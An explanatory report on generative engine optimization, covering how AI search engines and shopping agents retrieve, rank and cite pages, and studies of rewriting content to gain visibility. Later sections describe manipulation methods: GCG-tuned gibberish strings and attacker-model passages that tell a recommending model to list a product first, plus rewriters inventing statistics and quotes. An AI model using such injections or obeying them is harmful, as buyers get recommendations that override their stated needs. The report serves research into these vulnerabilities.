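# Writing content to sway language models and AI shopping agents

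## How language models find, rank and choose

Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the practice of editing one's own web pages, product listings or other text so that an AI search system shows, cites or recommends them more often. These systems, called generative engines, include ChatGPT with web search, Gemini and Perplexity. They retrieve pages and use a language model (a program that continues text one word fragment at a time) to write a single answer from them, with citations. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) coined the term in *GEO* on behalf of website owners, who had little control over when or how their content appeared in such answers. An industry now sells advice on GEO.

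The same kind of editing also targets shopping agents and model judges. Shopping agents are language-model systems that compare products and select or buy one for a user. Model judges are language models that score or compare texts such as essays, papers or job applications. Disputes over how well the editing works depend largely on where the edited text enters a system, so the report first explains how the systems work.

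### One query through a generative engine

When a user asks ChatGPT for "an affordable coffee machine", it may answer from what the model learned in training, without retrieving any web pages. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT searches automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and users can also turn search on manually.

If a search runs, the assistant usually rewrites the user's request first. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8, and ChatGPT sends a search partner the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". After reviewing the first results, it may send a narrower query about a single compound. It can also use saved memories, so it may add "vegan" to a restaurant search if the user once mentioned being vegan. Google does something similar called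 "query fan-out", which splits a complex query into parallel sub-queries and merges the results into one answer, as Search Engine Journal reports from an interview with a Google Search engineer. The coffee request might therefore become "best budget coffee machine 2026" and "espresso machine under $150 review". A seller's page has to match these generated queries rather than the user's own words.

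Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent 651 questions about US home internet to ChatGPT and Gemini 13 times through the companies' programming interfaces and logged what each engine searched for. ChatGPT, running on a small model, wrote about four keyword-style queries per question. It kept 43% of the question's words, added the current year to 23% of its queries, and added a brand that the user had not named to 28%. The queries from two runs on the same day overlapped by only 2.7%. A page owner therefore has no fixed query to write for, though the consumer apps may behave differently from the programming interfaces.

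Retrieval comes next. A search can only return pages in the engine's index, so a site must let the engine's crawler in. OpenAI's crawler is called OAI-Searchbot. Google's *AI features and your website* says that a page must be indexed and eligible to appear in ordinary search with a snippet to be used in Google's AI features, and lists no other technical requirements. The engine then scores indexed pages against its queries. The older method counts shared words and gives rare words more weight; BM25 is the standard formula. A newer method converts the query and the page into embeddings, long lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. A page about "cheap espresso makers" can then match "affordable coffee machine" with no word in common. In Chen and Koudas's logs, ChatGPT's ordering correlated more with similarity of meaning (0.20) than with shared words (0.08), but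 both correlations were weak, and most of the ordering came from signals they could not observe.

Many systems add a reranker, a second model that reorders the retrieved pages more carefully. The engine then places the best pages, whole or in extracts, in the language model's context, which is all the text available to the model as it writes. The context also holds instructions. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) includes a template from Aggarwal and colleagues that instructs the model to answer using only the search results provided and to put a citation after every sentence. The same prompt contains the user's question and the results.

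In the replay, ChatGPT consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages at the top of its own list, 12.2% of those at ranks six to ten, and 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20. All 22,315 URLs it cited came from its own searches. In 46% of cases where ChatGPT mentioned a brand that wasn't in the question, no cited page named that brand. A famous coffee-machine maker can therefore appear in an answer from the model's memory alone.

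### Being retrieved, being cited, being chosen

Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, sets this process out as a chain of functions. In condensed form:

$$q \;\to\; A \;\to\; R \;\to\; \pi(R)_{1:k} \;\to\; (Y, C)$$

Here $q$ is the query, $A$ is 1 if the engine searches and 0 if it does not, $R$ is the set of retrieved pages, $\pi(R)_{1:k}$ is the $k$ highest-ranked of those pages, $Y$ is the answer and $C$ its citations. The step each arrow represents also depends on the engine, the date, the user's location and history, and chance.

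A writer's text can act on this chain at two points: it can help the page into $R$, and it can help the page rise in the ranking or earn a citation once it is there. If an engine cites only what it has retrieved, the two multiply:

$$\Pr(\text{cited}) = \Pr(\text{retrieved}) \times \Pr(\text{cited} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

If an engine retrieves a coffee-machine page for one relevant request in a hundred and cites it a tenth of the time it is retrieved, the page gets one citation per thousand requests. An edit that doubles the citation rate after retrieval, which would be a very large effect in an experiment, raises that to two. Most published experiments measure only this citation rate. Aggarwal and colleagues, for instance, gave the model the top five Google results for each query, one of them edited, so the edited page always reached the model. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) instead puts the edited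 page back into the index and reruns the retriever, reranker and generator. Testing retrieval matters because, as Martinez notes, rewrites aimed at citation can make a page harder to retrieve.

With shopping agents, content can also influence the choice of product. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) studies this choice in a mock online shop. The agent opens the shop, searches for a product category, and takes a screenshot of the results page, which shows eight products in two rows of four, each with its title, price, rating and number of reviews. The screenshot goes to a model that can process images as well as text, along with a prompt that asks for a good product for a typical person. The model explains its reasoning and then calls the "add_to_cart" function on one item. The researchers left out product-detail pages to isolate the choice from the clicking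 and scrolling at which agents often fail.

They also built a version with no screenshot. The shop sends the eight products as a list in JSON, a common data format, and the model returns the number of the product it selects with a brief reason. This version suits agents that use shops' programming interfaces. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) reduces the task further, to two product cards and a one-word reply, "Left" or "Right". One of its two product categories is coffee machines priced from about $50 to $300.

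An answer from a generative engine can cite several coffee machines, and a reader can click on any of them, but a shopping agent puts only one in the basket. A listing that comes a close second sells nothing, so a small shift in how the model weighs a description can matter more than it would in a written answer. The seller controls only part of what the agent sees, chiefly the title, description and price. The platform sets the order of the items and assigns badges such as "Overall Pick".

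A language model acting as a judge takes the fewest steps. It scores a text against a set of criteria or picks the better of two texts. It normally retrieves nothing, because it already has the text. GEO research also relies on such judges. Aggarwal and colleagues define visibility as how much of an answer rests on a source and how early the source appears. For one of their visibility measures, they have a language model rate a citation's relevance, its influence on the answer and the likelihood of a click, among other things. Martinez objects that this judge comes from the same model family as the model that wrote the answers.

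### Why the seller's words and the user's share one stream

A language model takes in one sequence of text. For the coffee request, that sequence contains the developer's instructions, the user's question and several thousand words from people who sell coffee machines or earn commission on them. In Allouah and colleagues' JSON version, for example, the request to choose a good product and the sellers' product titles are a few lines apart in a single prompt.

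Chat systems mark which parts of the text came from the developer, the user or an outside tool. But these marks are part of the same sequence as the text, and the model has only learned in training to give some parts more authority than others. A sentence in a product description can therefore still affect the output in the way a sentence from the user would. The system also cannot discard the sellers' text, because it contains details such as the capacity of the water tank and the length of the warranty.

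That is why Martinez argues that optimization and manipulation share a channel, the text that the model processes. A clearer description, a string of odd characters found by computer search, and a hidden instruction to recommend a certain product all work by changing that text. In *Humanity's Last Choice*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) sort published methods by the part of the source they change, and they separate instructions addressed to the model from changes to wording, facts or layout. These categories help describe what a writer did, but the model receives the text without them.

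### What the writer can see

Methods also differ in how much the writer must know about the model that will read the text, here called the reader model. White-box methods require its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. With them, a writer can calculate how changing each word fragment would alter the probability of a desired output, such as the name of a particular coffee machine at the top of a list, and can search for effective strings far faster than by trial and error. Black-box methods require only the ability to query the model. The writer submits a version of the page, looks at the answer or ranking, revises the page and repeats. With a no-access method, the writer can neither inspect nor query the reader model, and instead follows general advice or tunes the text on another model and relies on transfer, meaning that the text keeps its effect on a model or prompt it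 wasn't tuned for.

Papers do not use these terms consistently. Aggarwal and colleagues call their framework black-box, but they wrote its nine rewriting strategies in advance and applied them without feedback from the engine, so the strategies are no-access as defined here. Wen and colleagues want comparisons between optimizers to hold feedback access, allowed edits and computing budget fixed. Otherwise, a high score may reflect more information about the target or more freedom to edit, rather than a better method.

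Ordinary publishers' access is somewhere between black-box and no-access. Martinez points out that they generally can't see the full set of retrieved pages, the ranking scores or the model's internal states. In Chen and Koudas's replay, however, OpenAI's programming interface did return the queries and the list of sources for each search. Gemini's returned the queries and the sources it used, but no ranked list.

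### Position in the list

Models often favour an item because of its position in a list. Chen and Koudas tested how this affects written answers by giving models eight real sources for each of 100 real questions and presenting those sources in eight different orders. ChatGPT's model cited a source in 60% of answers when it came first and in 43% when it came last. Gemini's model cited it in 57 to 59% of answers regardless of position. Where this bias exists, it distorts other measurements. For example, part of the steep fall in ChatGPT's citations from rank one to rank 20 comes from reading order rather than page quality. Shopping agents also show position effects, and Allouah and colleagues found that telling the model to ignore position did not remove them.

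Experiments on edited text therefore have to shuffle the order of the products. If the edited coffee-machine listing always came first, nobody could separate the effect of the edit from the effect of the slot. Buecheler and colleagues also balance their trials, so that the product with the added sales phrase appears first in exactly half of them and each product of a pair carries the phrase equally often. Even then, an agent that always answered "Left" would pick the edited product in exactly half the trials, and the average would look like indifference between the two products. Researchers have to check the choices slot by slot to notice this, and Buecheler and colleagues extend the warning to model judges that compare texts in pairs.

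### From ranked links to written answers

GEO's predecessor is search engine optimization (SEO), the craft of getting a page to the top of a search engine's list of links. In SEO, a page's average rank over the queries that matter is a simple measure of success, and a person still decides which links to open. In a generative engine, a source may supply half the answer or a single clause of it, and the user may never visit the page. An agent also makes the choice for the user.

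SEO is still relevant to AI search. *SAGEO Arena* assigns retrieval and ranking to SEO and only the generation step to GEO, and Google tells site owners that its existing SEO advice still applies to its AI features. But a high Google ranking is a poor predictor of what other engines retrieve. In Chen and Koudas's replay, 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results for the same queries.

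Published researchers disagree about how much a writer can gain by tailoring content to language models. Some think engines draw more of their answers from pages with clear prose, quotations and figures, so the edits that help are mostly improvements in presentation. Others think a short inserted string or instruction can put a chosen product at the top of a recommendation whatever its merits. A third group thinks most edits do little under a fair test, and even less once rivals make the same ones.

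## The case for rewriting pages to earn visibility

A site that reviews coffee machines earns money when people visit it. If a generative engine summarizes the review in its own answer, many of those people have no reason to click. Aggarwal and colleagues base their case for GEO on this loss of traffic, though they don't measure it. They argue that users get faster answers and developers get satisfied users, while website owners lose traffic to systems whose workings they can't see. They add that millions of small businesses depend on that traffic.

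As a remedy, they propose that owners compete for space in the answer by rewriting their own pages. They call their methods non-adversarial to distinguish them from the computer-generated strings that other researchers add to product pages. They expect small sites to gain the most, since a small site can't easily collect the inbound links that raise a page's rank in Google, but it can improve its text. Later researchers in this camp also claim that rewriting can help the engine and its users, because the edits that earn citations make pages clearer and more complete.

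### Measuring a share of the answer

Aggarwal and colleagues' simplest measure of visibility is the share of the answer's words that cite the source:

$$\text{Imp}_{wc}(c, r) = \frac{\sum_{s \in S_c} |s|}{\sum_{s \in S_r} |s|}$$

Here $r$ is the answer, $c$ is the source, $S_c$ is the set of sentences that cite it, $S_r$ is the set of all sentences in the answer, and $|s|$ is the number of words in sentence $s$. When a sentence cites two sources, each is credited with half its words.

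Readers pay more attention to the top of an answer, so a second formula discounts later sentences:

$$\text{Imp}_{pwc}(c, r) = \frac{\sum_{s \in S_c} |s| \cdot e^{-\text{pos}(s)/|S|}}{\sum_{s \in S_r} |s|}$$

The position $\text{pos}(s)$ is 1 for the first sentence, and $|S|$ is the number of sentences. Suppose an answer about coffee machines has four sentences of equal length, each citing a different site. The site cited in the first sentence scores $0.25 \times e^{-1/4} \approx 0.19$, and the site cited in the last scores $0.25 \times e^{-1} \approx 0.09$. Aggarwal and colleagues then rescale the scores to add up to 1, which gives the four sites 35%, 27%, 21% and 17% of the total. The discount is fairly mild, because the first sentence never counts for more than about 2.7 times the last, however long the answer is. Since the rescaled scores add up to 1, one site can gain only if others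 lose.

The researchers call the model-judged measure described earlier "subjective impression". GPT-3.5 rates each citation on seven aspects, and they rescale the ratings to have the same average and spread as the word-based scores.

### Nine rewrites in 2023

To test rewriting, Aggarwal and colleagues assembled GEO-bench (2023), a set of 10,000 queries from nine sources, including real Bing and Google searches, Reddit questions, essay questions from an Oxford college and queries written by GPT-4. About 80% of the queries are informational. Each query comes with the text of the top five Google results.

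They tested on 1,000 of these queries. For each one they picked one of the five pages at random, had a model rewrite it in nine ways, and compared the answers that the same model wrote with and without each rewrite. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, also judged the results on the subjective measure.

| Rewrite | What it does to the page | Position-adjusted visibility | Subjective impression |
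|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leaves it alone | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| Keyword stuffing | Adds words from the query | 17.7 | 20.2 |
| Unique words | Adds unusual vocabulary | 20.5 | 20.4 |
| Authoritative | Makes the tone confident and persuasive | 21.3 | 22.9 |
| Easy to understand | Simplifies the language | 22.0 | 20.5 |
| Technical terms | Adds specialist vocabulary | 22.7 | 21.4 |
| Cite sources | Adds references to credible sources | 24.6 | 21.9 |
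| Fluency | Smooths the prose | 24.7 | 21.9 |
| Statistics | Replaces qualitative statements with figures | 25.2 | 23.7 |
| Quotation | Adds quotations from credible sources | 27.2 | 24.7 |

Five pages share 100 points, so an untouched page scores around 20, as expected. Adding quotations raises a page's share of the answer from about a fifth to more than a quarter. This relative gain of 41% is the source of the paper's headline figure of "up to 40%".

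Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that keyword stuffing, an old SEO habit, does little or nothing in generative engines. Their tables support that conclusion more clearly than they show any harm. Keyword stuffing lowers the word-based score in the main results, but in a second table, which includes error margins, it scores level with the untouched page. Its subjective impression score is slightly higher than the untouched page's in both tables. The paper also reports no significant improvement from an authoritative tone, though the scores rise by 10% and 19% on the two measures.

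The best rewrite depended on the subject. Adding statistics helped most with queries about law and government, debate, and opinion. Adding quotations worked best for people and society, explanations, and history, while an authoritative tone suited debate. These rankings are a rough guide, because the paper doesn't give the size of the gains and GPT-4 assigned the categories. On a subset of 200 queries, combining improved fluency with added statistics beat every method used alone by more than 5.5%.

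The claim about small sites rests on a test in which the researchers rewrote all five pages at once. When they added citations to every page, visibility rose 115% for the page Google ranked fifth and fell 30% for the top-ranked page. They describe this as a way to "democratize the digital space". But a small increase can be a large percentage gain for a page that starts with little visibility, and Google's fifth result isn't necessarily a small business.

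They also tested the rewrites on Perplexity, with 200 queries. Perplexity didn't let them choose which web pages it read, so they uploaded the page texts as files and had it answer from those. This tests how Perplexity writes an answer but not how it searches. Quotations raised the word-based score from 24.1 to 29.1, and statistics raised it to 26.2. Statistics raised subjective impression the most, from 24.7 to 33.9. Keyword stuffing again lowered the word-based score (to 21.9) and raised subjective impression (to 28.1). Citing sources raised the word-based score slightly but lowered subjective impression to 19.0.

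These figures describe a model that is several generations old, and some later researchers could not reproduce the gains. But the experimental design has lasted: researchers keep the set of retrieved pages constant, edit one page, and measure how its share of the answer changes.

### Learning an engine's preferences from its citations

Aggarwal and colleagues chose their nine rewrites by hand. AutoGEO, which Wu, Zhong and colleagues introduced in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, instead extracts its advice from the engine's own answers:

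1. A model answers a query from five retrieved pages. The program computes each page's visibility and picks the two pages with the widest gap, say a coffee-machine guide that supplied half the answer and a shop page that supplied none of it.
2. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, receives the query, both pages and the name of the winner, and writes an explanation of why the engine probably preferred it.
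3. The same model condenses the explanation into general rules, for instance that a page should use clear headings.
4. After thousands of queries, the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro merges similar rules. There are too many to read at once, so it works in batches and then merges the results until one list remains.
5. Finally, it strips out references to any particular query. A rule that says only "answer the user's question" disappears.

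Roughly fifteen rules remain. For research questions, they include putting the conclusion first, explaining causes and mechanisms, attributing claims to credible sources, keeping a neutral tone, and removing advertisements and navigation links. Some of the rules for shopping questions are different, such as giving model numbers and technical specifications and weighing pros and cons.

Wu and colleagues labelled the rules with keywords to compare them. On the same questions, the rules for engines built on Gemini, GPT and Claude models shared 79% to 84% of their keywords. The subject mattered more than the engine, as the shopping rules shared only 35% to 40% of their keywords with the rules from the two general query sets.

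The explanations in step 2 are guesses by one model about another. The prompt also lists qualities to look for, including directness, completeness, structure and conciseness, so it isn't surprising that the same qualities appear in the final rules. The results of applying the rules are better evidence, since each one raised visibility when the researchers used it alone, and the full list did better than any single rule.

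AutoGEO uses the list in two ways. The simpler version gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a page and the rules and asks for a rewrite that an engine is more likely to cite. The other trains Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to do the same job at about 1/140 of the cost. The small model first learns by imitating rewrites from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini rewrote 10,000 pages, and the researchers kept the 4,976 rewrites that gained on every visibility measure, preserved more than 80% of the original's key points and contradicted none of them.

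The small model then learns by trial and error. It writes eight versions of a page, and each version earns a reward with three parts:

$$R = \tilde{R}_{\text{out}} + \tilde{R}_{\text{rule}} + \tilde{R}_{\text{sem}}$$

$R_{\text{out}}$ is the visibility of the rewritten page in the engine's answer, $R_{\text{rule}}$ is the fraction of rules it follows according to a model judge, and $R_{\text{sem}}$ measures agreement with the original's key points. The tildes mean the program puts each part on a common scale within the group of eight, so that no part dominates. Training then makes versions with above-average rewards more likely. The rule reward mattered most. Without it, the small model's score on research questions dropped from 38.5 to 31.4.

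An unedited page scored 20.2 on those questions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite writing the answers. The larger rewriter raised that to 43.8, so one page of five supplied more than two-fifths of the answer. The score rose from 19.4 to 34.9 on GEO-bench (2023) and from 18.3 to 34.1 on shopping questions. The smaller rewriter reached 27.1 and 25.3 on those two sets. The paper's headline gain of 36% is lower because it averages the two rewriters and compares them with the best 2023 method, fluency, rather than with an unedited page. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did the rewrites for the 2023 methods, so the comparison is fair in that important respect. But AutoGEO's instructions let the rewriter use any other technique that might earn citations, so the rules may not account for the whole gain.

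Results also varied by engine. When Claude 3 Haiku wrote the answers on GEO-bench (2023), the larger rewriter raised a page's visibility only from 19.3 to 22.3.

"Cooperatively" in the title refers to the other half of the evaluation, which measures whether the engine's answers get worse. GPT-4o mini checked how many key points from a reference answer each response covered and how many it contradicted. It also checked whether claims carried citations, whether the cited pages supported those claims, and how clear and insightful the writing was. For research questions on the Gemini engine, answer quality did not fall. Coverage of key points rose from 40.3% to 42.4%, contradictions stayed at about 0.3%, and clarity and insight rose by two or three points.

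Rewriting reduced citation quality in some tests. The share of claims with a citation fell from 96.8% to 94.5% on the shopping questions, and the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 83.5% to 78.8% with Claude 3 Haiku on GEO-bench (2023). Still, rewriting compared well with outright manipulation. Two injected instructions telling the engine to disregard the other pages reached a visibility of only about 31 on the research questions and lowered most quality scores.

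### Searching over prompts and page features

AutoGEO learns rules and then applies them. Two other projects search directly for whatever gets a better result. One varies the prompt a seller gives to a rewriting model, and the other varies the features of the page.

Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *E-GEO*, chose online shopping because it offers a simpler measure of success than a share of an answer. A shopping assistant often returns a ranked list, and shoppers are more likely to click on and buy products near the top. The researchers collected 13,746 requests based on posts in a Reddit forum about durable goods and paired each with ten Amazon listings. In one request, a shopper wants a toaster that won't burn the bread or throw it on the floor, and doubts that a $100 model is noticeably better than a $25 one. A language model ranks the ten listings, and a rewriter edits one of them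 without seeing the request. The model then ranks them again, and the score is the number of places the edited listing gained.

The first prompt was one a busy seller might write, a single sentence asking a chatbot to make the description rank higher. Averaged over five ranking models and 2,000 test cases, GPT-5's rewrites gained 0.56 of a place and Claude Sonnet 4.5's gained 0.57, while GPT-4.1's lost 0.03 and GPT-4o mini's lost 0.36. Of fifteen prompts with hand-written advice tried with GPT-4.1, eleven did worse than the single sentence. When GPT-5 did the ranking, an authoritative tone lowered the description by 1.4 places and advertising language lowered it by about two.

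Bagga and colleagues used an automated search to find better rewriting prompts. GPT-4.1 rewrote a batch of listings, four ranking models scored the results, and another copy of GPT-4.1 read the full record of scores and proposed a better prompt. They repeated this for twenty batches from each of the fifteen starting prompts. Of the 75 combinations of prompt and ranking model, 63 improved, including many with GPT-5 and Claude, which were not used in the search. The fifteen prompts also moved toward the same advice, which was to preserve the facts, match the words buyers are likely to use, include relevant keywords and make the text easy to scan.

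The gains were still small. The best optimized prompt produced an average gain of about 0.29 places out of ten, roughly half of what GPT-5 or Claude achieved with a plain one-sentence prompt. A seller would have gained more by switching to a better rewriting model than by perfecting the prompt for GPT-4.1.

Bagga and colleagues also tested whether their gains came from better listings or from fooling the ranker. In every ranking prompt, they told the model to demote manipulative descriptions and list them as questionable. They then optimized three deceptive prompts to rank well and avoid detection. With GPT-5, the prompt that called for extreme superlatives and guarantees at first lowered listings by more than four places and had a 100% flag rate. After optimization, it called for a neutral, factual tone, raised listings by half a place and had a flag rate below 8%. The researchers take this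 as evidence that, under such a defence, improving the content works and manipulation doesn't. Part of the pattern follows from the set-up, since a model told to demote suspicious listings will rank them low. A low flag rate also doesn't show that the listings are honest, because the model could miss plausible lies.

*Think Before Writing* (Liu and Xu, 2026) presents FeatGEO, a system that writes new pages instead of editing existing ones. It describes a page by 13 features, such as the density of statistics, the number of quotations, the depth of headings and the reading level. It searches over settings of these features, starting from those of pages that an engine already cites often on the topic. GPT-4o mini writes a page for each of eight settings, and the system places each page among five Google results and scores it on visibility and on quality as rated by a model. The system discards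 any setting that another beats on both scores, makes random changes to the rest, and repeats the process for eight rounds.

With six pages competing, FeatGEO raised the starting pages' scores from 13.3 to 18.3 (37%) when GPT-4o mini wrote the answers, from 8.9 to 15.4 (73%) with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 5.2 to 10.2 (96%) with Qwen-plus. The model-rated quality of the answers also rose slightly. When Liu and Xu held one feature at a time at its minimum, statistics and cited sources mattered most, which fits the 2023 results.

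On the same pages, though, all nine of the 2023 rewrites lowered visibility. Liu and Xu suggest that a page already written by a language model has little room for improvement. On pages written by people, eight of the nine rewrites helped, but mostly by a point or two from a base of 18.7, while AutoGEO's rules added 4.1. FeatGEO also had an advantage over the fixed rewrites because it could test dozens of versions on the engine before choosing one.

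### Were the added facts true?

Adding quotations and statistics increased visibility most in 2023, and statistics and cited sources mattered most in FeatGEO. A page becomes more useful when its owner adds real figures. But if a language model makes the figures up, the page gains visibility through fabrication, and it is hard to defend rewriting as a legitimate alternative to manipulation.

Aggarwal and colleagues report no check that the additions were true, and they describe no step in which the rewriting model looked anything up. They class adding statistics as an edit that improves presentation without needing extra content. Yet in one of their examples, the rewrite adds "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade" to a page about robots and jobs, and the page's visibility rises by 65.5%. In another, the rewrite adds a reference to a survey by an "International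 Chocolate Consumption Research Group" to a sentence about Swiss chocolate consumption, and visibility rises by 132%.

AutoGEO has more safeguards, but they protect the original page's content and don't verify what the rewriter adds, even though its rules call for data, named examples and authoritative sources. In the paper's case study, the original paragraph introduces topics for a five-minute speech about euthanasia. The rewrite drops those topics and opens with a definition of euthanasia and a summary of the arguments for and against it. The checks on the engine's answers test only whether a cited page supports a claim, so an invented statistic would pass as long as the engine copied it correctly.

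A language model generated FeatGEO's test pages, which are advertisements for brands it was free to invent. The prompt calls for "impressive statistics" and "authentic-sounding quotes about the brand". Liu and Xu acknowledge that generated content may contain false statements and call this a problem for every GEO method that relies on language models. Although their results reveal a lot about what engines cite, they provide very little evidence of what an honest business could gain.

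Other researchers included the requirement to stay factual in the rewriting prompt. In *AgenticGEO* (2026), which presents a self-evolving system for GEO, the prompt for an authoritative tone prohibits adding or removing facts, and the one for technical language prohibits new claims. Bagga and colleagues also told their rewriters to stay factual, and had three volunteers compare 100 rewritten listings with the originals. The volunteers' scores for faithfulness averaged 91 out of 100, with none below 77. This is the most direct check in this group of studies, but it covers only one of the optimized prompts and assumes the original listings are accurate.

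The fluency rewrite is the safest basis for the case because it requires no new facts. It raised visibility by 28% in the 2023 experiment and by 22% when Wu and colleagues repeated it on the same query set with Gemini models. A page owner with real test data might do better by adding it, but none of these experiments compared true figures with invented ones.

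## The case that inserted text can decide a recommendation

Some researchers think a page can gain visibility without becoming clearer, fuller or better supported, the improvements that advocates of rewriting rely on. In their experiments, a seller adds a passage to one product's text without changing the product, its price or any rival listing. The passage may look like gibberish to a person, or it may tell the model which product to recommend. If it moves the product from the bottom of a recommendation to the top, the seller has overridden the buyer's request.

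The seller can't choose the engine, the instructions or the rival listings, but in these experiments control of its own listing is often enough.

### A string tuned on ten coffee machines

*Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (Kumar and Lakkaraju, 2024) uses a catalogue of ten fictitious coffee machines. Each machine has one line of JSON with its name, description, price, customer rating, capacity and ideal buyer. All ten lines go into a single prompt, between an instruction to give a numbered list of recommendations and a user's request for an affordable coffee machine. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, writes the answer. The researchers rank the machines in the order the answer first mentions them.

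They then add a strategic text sequence (STS) to one field of one machine's entry. A computer search chooses the contents of this short string, and it needs a number to minimize. Since a winning answer contains "1." followed by the target's name, the researchers use the cross-entropy loss of exactly that text:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p_\theta\big(y^* \mid x(s)\big) = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p_\theta\big(y^*_t \mid x(s),\, y^*_{1:t-1}\big)$$

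Here $s$ is the inserted string, $x(s)$ is the whole prompt including that string, $y^*$ is the desired text of $m$ tokens (word fragments), and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The loss is 6.9 if the model gives the desired text a probability of 0.1%, and about 0.1 if the probability is 90%.

The search uses an algorithm called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which other researchers developed to get past chatbots' safety training. It starts from a row of asterisks. At each step, it uses the model's weights to estimate how swapping in other tokens would change the loss, picks a random position in the string, and puts in one of the tokens estimated to lower the loss most. The procedure doesn't reward meaning, so the finished string is a jumble of word fragments and punctuation.

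The main target was the ColdBrew Master, which costs $199. Without the inserted text, Llama-2 almost never recommended it to a user who wanted something affordable. Within 100 steps of the search for that text, the machine became the top recommendation, and it usually kept that place in 200 further answers. The answer that Kumar and Lakkaraju print describes it as relatively inexpensive. The same answer also ranks a $349 machine third, so the model wasn't applying the user's budget strictly to the other products either.

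A shopper on a budget might ignore a $199 machine even at the top of the list. To address this, Kumar and Lakkaraju repeated the experiment with the $89 QuickBrew Express, which usually came second. It never came first without an inserted string but often did with one, although the search for the string took longer and at first made its rank worse.

Both results depended on the order of products in the catalogue. When the researchers shuffled the ten products, the string for the ColdBrew Master improved that product's rank in only about 40% of runs and made no difference in nearly all the others. The string for the QuickBrew Express lowered its product's rank about as often as it raised it. Much of the strings' apparent power therefore came from being fitted to one particular arrangement of the text.

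The researchers fixed much of this by shuffling the products at every step of the search, so the string had to work in many arrangements. In their charts, the retuned strings helped in far more runs and hurt in few.

Finding even the retuned strings took information that no ordinary seller has: Llama-2's weights, the full prompt, the user's exact request and the text of all nine rivals. Kumar and Lakkaraju note that strings the same algorithm produced for other models have also gotten past GPT-4's safety training, but they tested their own strings only on Llama-2. Tuned strings also tend to work less well with prompts they weren't tuned for. The experiment shows that a meaningless string can override a stated preference, but not that a shop could produce one for an engine it can't inspect.

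### What moves a ranking before anyone attacks it

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, used real products instead of invented ones. Their dataset, RAGDOLL, covers 50 product categories, from beard trimmers to tents, and contains 1,147 pages from manufacturers' own websites. The experiments used one page from each of eight brands per category, cut to at most 1,000 characters. A model received all eight pages in random order and had to recommend products, giving each its own paragraph. The first product mentioned scored eight points and the last scored one.

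Before testing any attacks, the researchers measured what the models' rankings normally depend on. Famous brands usually have polished pages, so they had to separate the effect of the name from the effect of the page. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each page to describe each of the other products in its category, changing the names but keeping the rest of the text. They could then combine any name with any page in any position and compute each factor's F-statistic, the variation in scores between groups divided by the variation within them. A value near 1 means the factor makes no meaningful difference.

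With tablets, for example, almost any product name ranked low when the researchers put it on the page for the CHUWI brand. The Samsung name ranked high on every page except CHUWI's. Across the 50 categories, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B relied heavily on product names, and page content had little effect on GPT-4 Turbo's rankings. Every model tended to rank products higher when they came early in its context. For Mixtral 8x22B, position had a median F-statistic of about 127, which was too large to fit on the researchers' chart.

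The prompt displayed the brand and product name prominently before each page, which may have increased the influence of names. Still, the result suggests that a weak brand would start at a disadvantage with a model like GPT-4 Turbo, and that a better description would do little to overcome it.

### Text written by a model that can see the ranking

Pfrommer and colleagues then tried to promote the lowest-ranked product in each category. Instead of gradients, they used a second language model as the attacker, adapting a method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning:

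1. The attacking model reads a record of its earlier attempts and the scores they earned. It reasons about what to improve and writes several new passages.
2. The program puts each passage at the start of the target's page, asks the recommending model for two answers, and averages the target's scores.
3. It keeps the best passages as starting points for the next round and discards the rest. The search ends early if a passage averages more than seven points out of eight.

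This black-box method produces passages in fluent English. The published examples mix praise for the product with instructions to list it first. In *Controlling Output Rankings in Generative Engines for LLM-based Search*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) class the method as direct instruction injection, together with work from the same year by Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr.

| Recommending model | Average places gained | Share of the possible gain |
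|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6.0 | 96% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.0 | 83% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 4.1 | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.4 | 58% |
| Perplexity's Sonar Large Online | 2.9 | 54% |

The last column divides the gain by the distance between the product's original score and first place. With GPT-4 Turbo, the target product rose on average from roughly seventh place to second.

GPT-4 Turbo is the most informative case because it barely responded to ordinary differences between pages, yet a passage inserted into a page moved the product five places. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions makes them sensitive to anything that looks like an instruction, wherever it appears in the context. That would explain why the inserted text worked so much better than a good description, but the experiment can't confirm it because the passages combined instructions with praise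 and the researchers didn't test the two separately.

GPT-4 Turbo was also easier to manipulate than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers conclude that more capable models aren't necessarily more robust, and they suspect that future models may be more vulnerable if those models read their sources more closely. Two OpenAI models are weak evidence of a trend, but the comparison is a reason not to assume that the problem will disappear as models improve.

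In one respect, the scores overstate what a seller would gain. The prompt required the recommending model to include all eight products, so even the lowest-ranked one got a paragraph. Real engines leave out most candidates, so a product that rose from eighth to fourth in the experiment might still go unmentioned in a real answer.

### A test on Perplexity

The Perplexity figure comes from the closest thing to a live test in this work. In 2024, Perplexity offered no programming interface to its full search tool, so Pfrommer and colleagues used Sonar Large Online, a Perplexity model that could read web pages. They put altered copies of the product pages on their own server, using random characters in the addresses so that the model couldn't infer the brand from them. In the query, they listed these addresses and asked the model to read and compare the pages.

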